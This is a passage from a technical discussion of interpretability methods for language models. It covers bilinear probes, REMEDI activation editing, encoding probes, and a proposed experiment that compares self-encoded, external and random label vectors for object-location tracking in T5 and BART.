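That supports the probe's 75% score less than it may seem to. As Kim and Schuster object, every spliced beaker had been drained, so the experiment provides no evidence about amounts and colours. An output also counts as consistent if it doesn't mention the beaker. BART could omit the beaker without representing it as empty if "drain" attached a tag that made the model less likely to mention it.

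Newer models seem to use a tag of this sort for removed objects. Tang and colleagues tested putting a removed object back, as in "Remove the peach in Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0." CodeLlama-13B still left the object out in 62% of tests, but Llama-3.1-70B did so in only 1%. A researcher could run a similar test on beakers by draining one, pouring two units back in, and splicing its description into another text. A model that represents the contents should be able to drain those two units, whereas a lingering tag would make it avoid the beaker.

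The splice also moves eight whole vectors, while the probe uses only certain directions within them. Li and colleagues accept that the experiment relates the representations to behaviour "in only a very general sense". A closer test would change the activation only along the probe's directions. If the score is *eᵀWh*, adding a positive multiple of *Wᵀ*(*e*_empty − *e*_full) to *h* raises the score for "empty" relative to "full" and leaves everything perpendicular to that direction unchanged. If the model then stopped draining the beaker, that would show that it responds to a direction the probe uses.

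### A map trained by its effect on the output

Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, made this kind of intervention the training objective. Their method, REMEDI, takes a self-encoded label *h*_attr, such as the one for "plays the oboe", and changes the activation of an entity, such as "John", to

*z* = *h*_entity + *Wh*_attr + *b*.

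The researchers trained *W* and *b* on examples of what the model should write after the change. For the prompt "John went to work at", the change should make "the concert hall" more likely. When the model already strongly predicts a different answer about the entity, a second term in the objective lowers the probability of that answer. A third term limits changes to the model's predictions for the words in between.

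The same *W* can then serve as a probe. The score of an attribute is *h*_entityᵀ(*Wh*_attr + *b*), computed from the unedited activation. If "is located in Arizona" scores higher than "is located in London" for London Bridge, the method predicts that the model will get the location wrong. The term with *b* is the same for both attributes, so it cancels when the two scores are compared, leaving the bilinear form of the 2021 probe. But this *W* was not trained to identify which attributes an activation contains, so it had less opportunity to learn which propositions are usually true.

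Hernandez and colleagues tested the method on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They predicted errors about background facts in one setting and cases where the model would ignore a new fact in the prompt in the other. The table gives the φ coefficient, a correlation between predicted and actual errors that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

| Method | Background facts | Facts in the prompt |
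|---|---|---|
| Label vector used directly, without *W* | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 2021-style probe, trained on true facts | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Same probe, trained on the model's own answers | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| REMEDI | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| REMEDI on a GPT-J with random weights | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Classifier trained on the model's errors | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Every row except the last uses labels from the model under study, yet φ ranges from 0.04 to 0.43. REMEDI only slightly outperforms the 2021-style probe, and the comparison somewhat favours REMEDI because the task is to predict what the model will say, whereas the other probe was trained to predict what is true.

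The random-weight control also shows why the choice of measure matters. It scored higher than REMEDI on F1, another common measure of error detection (0.54 versus 0.39 for background facts). A random network probably ranks the wrong answer first about half the time, and guessing gives an F1 score near 0.5 when errors are that common.

REMEDI was much better at changing facts than at reading them. On 5,000 test edits, it made the new fact more likely than the old one 98.2% of the time, and it did about as well with GPT2-XL and Llama-2-13b. As a probe, its φ was only 0.05 and 0.01 in the two settings for GPT2-XL, and 0.19 and 0.07 for Llama-2-13b. This may be because the vectors it adds in this task are many times longer than the activations they change. An edit that large may produce the intended answer even if the model doesn't normally store the fact in that direction. A successful edit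 is therefore limited evidence that the same direction is good for reading the fact.

The edits suggest that *W* learned something more general than a list of attributes. About a third of the test edits used an attribute absent from training, and 95.5% of these worked, compared with 99.5% for attributes seen in training. However, the researchers matched attributes by exact wording, so some of the new ones may be close paraphrases of old ones.

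REMEDI changes how *W* is trained but not where the labels come from. An extension could replace *h*_attr with a vector from an external encoder and train a new *W*. If the edits and predictions worked as well as before, the method wouldn't depend on the model's own sentence vectors.

### Predicting activations from labels

Another approach reverses the direction of the probe. Shen and colleagues call this an encoding probe. They describe each input with several blocks of features, such as speaker identity or grammatical category, and fit a penalised linear regression that predicts the model's activations from them. They report the unexplained variance,

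*SS*_res / *SS*_tot = 1 − *R*²,

where *SS*_res is the sum of squared prediction errors and *SS*_tot is the total squared variation in the activations. They then remove one block and fit the regression again. The rise in unexplained variance measures what that block contributes beyond the others.

The reconstruction test can give very different results from ordinary decoding. In the speech model wav2vec2, an ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. But removing the phonetic features worsened the reconstruction more than removing speaker identity did. After fine-tuning for speaker identification, a probe could still decode speech sounds from the top layers, although phonetic features explained almost none of the variance in those layers.

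For the circularity question, the main advantage of predicting state vectors from labels is that the prediction target stays the same when the labels change. A researcher could predict a beaker's state vector from BART's label for its true contents, then from an external encoder's label for the same contents. Both regressions would have the same variance to explain. In ordinary decoding, which predicts labels from state vectors, changing the labels also changes how close together the candidate answers are.

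However, if each example has one true label and the label vectors are linearly independent, a regression without a penalty can map each label vector to the average state vector of its examples, whatever the label vectors are. Label vectors from any source, including random codes, then explain the same share of variance on the training data as BART's own vectors. As with a bilinear probe, differences between sources arise from the penalty, from linear dependence, or on labels that are missing from training.

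Here too, BART's vector for "the third beaker has 2 blue" may predict the state vector only because the description contains the same words. To check this, a researcher could fit the regression with one block for the initial contents and another for the final contents, then remove the second. On beakers that changed, the rise in unexplained variance would estimate what the label for the final contents adds beyond the words of the description.

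The number of entries in a label also affects how much it contributes. When Shen and colleagues compressed 100-entry word vectors to 25 entries, the vectors kept about 57% of their contribution, and at 10 entries they kept about 29%. A comparison between a 768-entry self-encoded label and a short feature list would therefore favour the longer label even if both came from outside the model. However, the number of inputs alone doesn't explain the contributions, because shuffling a block of inputs among the examples did nearly as much damage as deleting it.

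### The closest existing comparisons

No published study appears to have tested symbolic, frozen-external and self-encoded labels on the same state vectors. The 2021 feature-list experiment tested two of the three, but it also replaced fixed label vectors with trainable ones. Dingeto swapped reconstructors while keeping the activations and explanations fixed, but included no symbolic labels.

*CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) provides a partial precedent from image recognition. It tested the same image classifier with four text encoders, and accuracy ranged only from 75.73% to 75.80%. The paper's explanation is that even the weaker encoders capture the meaning of class names. All four encoders were external, so the experiment shows that one external source can replace another, at least for that task, but it does not test self-encoded labels.

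Liu's work on stories about people and objects shows why such a comparison has to keep the probe fixed. With the same frozen activations of Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy at locating objects ranged from 42.0% for a linear probe that predicted the locations directly to 99.6% for a recurrent network that first decoded people's locations and objects' holders. The decoder that had reached 98.1% scored only 51.5% when Liu trained it directly on object locations. That change also removed the fixed rule and used different training labels, so the gap isn't due only to how the labels were represented.

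### A proposed comparison

The following design is a proposal and has no results. It changes only the label vectors and keeps the activations, data, probe type and label dimension the same.

Alchemy is a poor choice of data because so few of its beakers test more than copying or draining. The boxes dataset that Tang and colleagues used would be better. Kim and Schuster designed it so that no operation simply empties a box, so a single word can't determine what a box contains. One version includes instructions such as "Move contents of Box 1 to Box 2", which move objects without naming them. After fine-tuning on the dataset, T5 learned to track objects to a useful degree.

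T5's encoder attends to tokens in both directions, so the vectors for an object's mention in the opening description could encode where the object ends up. A researcher should test this before training a probe by copying the vectors for "apple" from a text where the apple ends up in Box 3 into one where it ends up in Box 5, then prompting T5 for the contents of Box 3. If no such copy changes the answer, these vectors are a poor place to look for the location, and the researcher should try other tokens.

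For each object, the probe would choose among labels such as "the apple is in Box 0" and "the apple is in Box 1". With 100 objects and seven boxes, there are 700 labels, few enough to be linearly independent in T5-base's 768 dimensions. Five sources would supply the vectors:

- **Self-encoded:** T5 encodes each sentence, as in 2021.
- **Shuffled:** each proposition gets the T5 vector of another proposition, chosen at random and kept throughout. The set of similarities is the same, but they link the wrong propositions.
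- **Random-weight encoder:** a T5 without training encodes the sentences.
- **External:** a text encoder from another family, such as GTE, encodes the sentences.
- **Random codes:** each proposition gets its own random vector as a symbolic label.

All the label vectors would have 768 entries and the same average length, and none would change during training. The researcher would tune the penalty on *W* separately for each source and try both small and large training sets. The comparison would also take little compute, since in 2021 fine-tuning the language model and training the probe each took less than five hours on a single GPU.

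Training would leave out two of the seven boxes for each object, both as answers and as candidates, and the omitted pair would vary by object. The main test would use the five remaining boxes, where guessing is right 20% of the time. A separate test would have the probe choose between the two omitted boxes, where guessing is right 50% of the time. Both tests would have separate results for moved and unmoved objects.

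### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ in which label sources should do equally well.

| Explanation | Object–box pairs seen in training | Pairs missing from training |
|---|---|---|
| The activations contain the location and the probe needs no help from similar labels | All five sources about equal | Self-encoded, external and random-weight labels above 50% |
| Labels help because they share words | Self-encoded, external and random-weight labels equal, and above the other two | The same three equal and above 50% |
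| Labels help because text encoders learn similar meanings | Self-encoded and external labels equal, and above random-weight labels | The same order |
| Labels help because they come from the probed model | Self-encoded labels above external ones | The same order |

On missing pairs, random codes and shuffled labels should both stay near 50% under every explanation, because nothing connects them to the right trained examples. If shuffled labels do worse than random codes on pairs seen in training, misleading similarities are lowering the probe's accuracy.

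Copying the initial location would produce a high score on unmoved objects and a low one on moved objects. If encoder labels have an advantage only on unmoved objects, that advantage would therefore be weak evidence of state tracking. The most informative cases are objects that moved without being named. A classifier that sees only the words of the text should be another baseline.

Learned meaning can help little in the Boxes dataset, because knowing where an apple is doesn't help predict where a pear is. It would therefore be surprising if probes did clearly better there with self-encoded and external labels than with random-weight ones. TextWorld would be a better place to test whether learned meaning helps, because some of its facts imply others, such as a locked door also being closed.

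With plenty of training data, the random-code score on moved objects is a conservative estimate of what the activations contain, because similarities between labels can't raise it. The gap between the scores for self-encoded labels and random codes is then a rough upper limit on inflation, since some of the gap may be real content that the probe with random codes failed to learn.

### Two models and two sets of labels

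If self-encoded labels beat external ones, T5 may simply write better label vectors than the other encoder. Running the comparison on a second model would separate this from the effect of a shared source. Suppose the researcher fine-tunes BART on the same data and tests every combination of states and labels. These invented scores show two possible outcomes:

| Activations | T5 labels, outcome A | BART labels, outcome A | T5 labels, outcome B | BART labels, outcome B |
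|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 80 | 74 | 80 | 74 |
| BART | 76 | 70 | 70 | 76 |

An experiment on T5 alone would give the same six-point lead in both outcomes. In outcome A, T5's labels are better for BART too, so sharing a source contributes nothing. In outcome B, each model does best with its own labels. If *s*(T5, BART) is the score for T5's activations with BART's labels, the relevant quantity is

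*s*(T5, T5) + *s*(BART, BART) − *s*(T5, BART) − *s*(BART, T5).

It equals 0 in outcome A and 12 in outcome B, or six points per model.

Even outcome B wouldn't prove the extra points are spurious, because a model's own labels may make real information easier to read. The researcher could check by shifting T5's activations along each probe's directions and asking T5 where the object is. If directions from T5's labels changed its answers more reliably than directions of equal length from BART's labels, the higher score would reflect a better match to what T5 uses.
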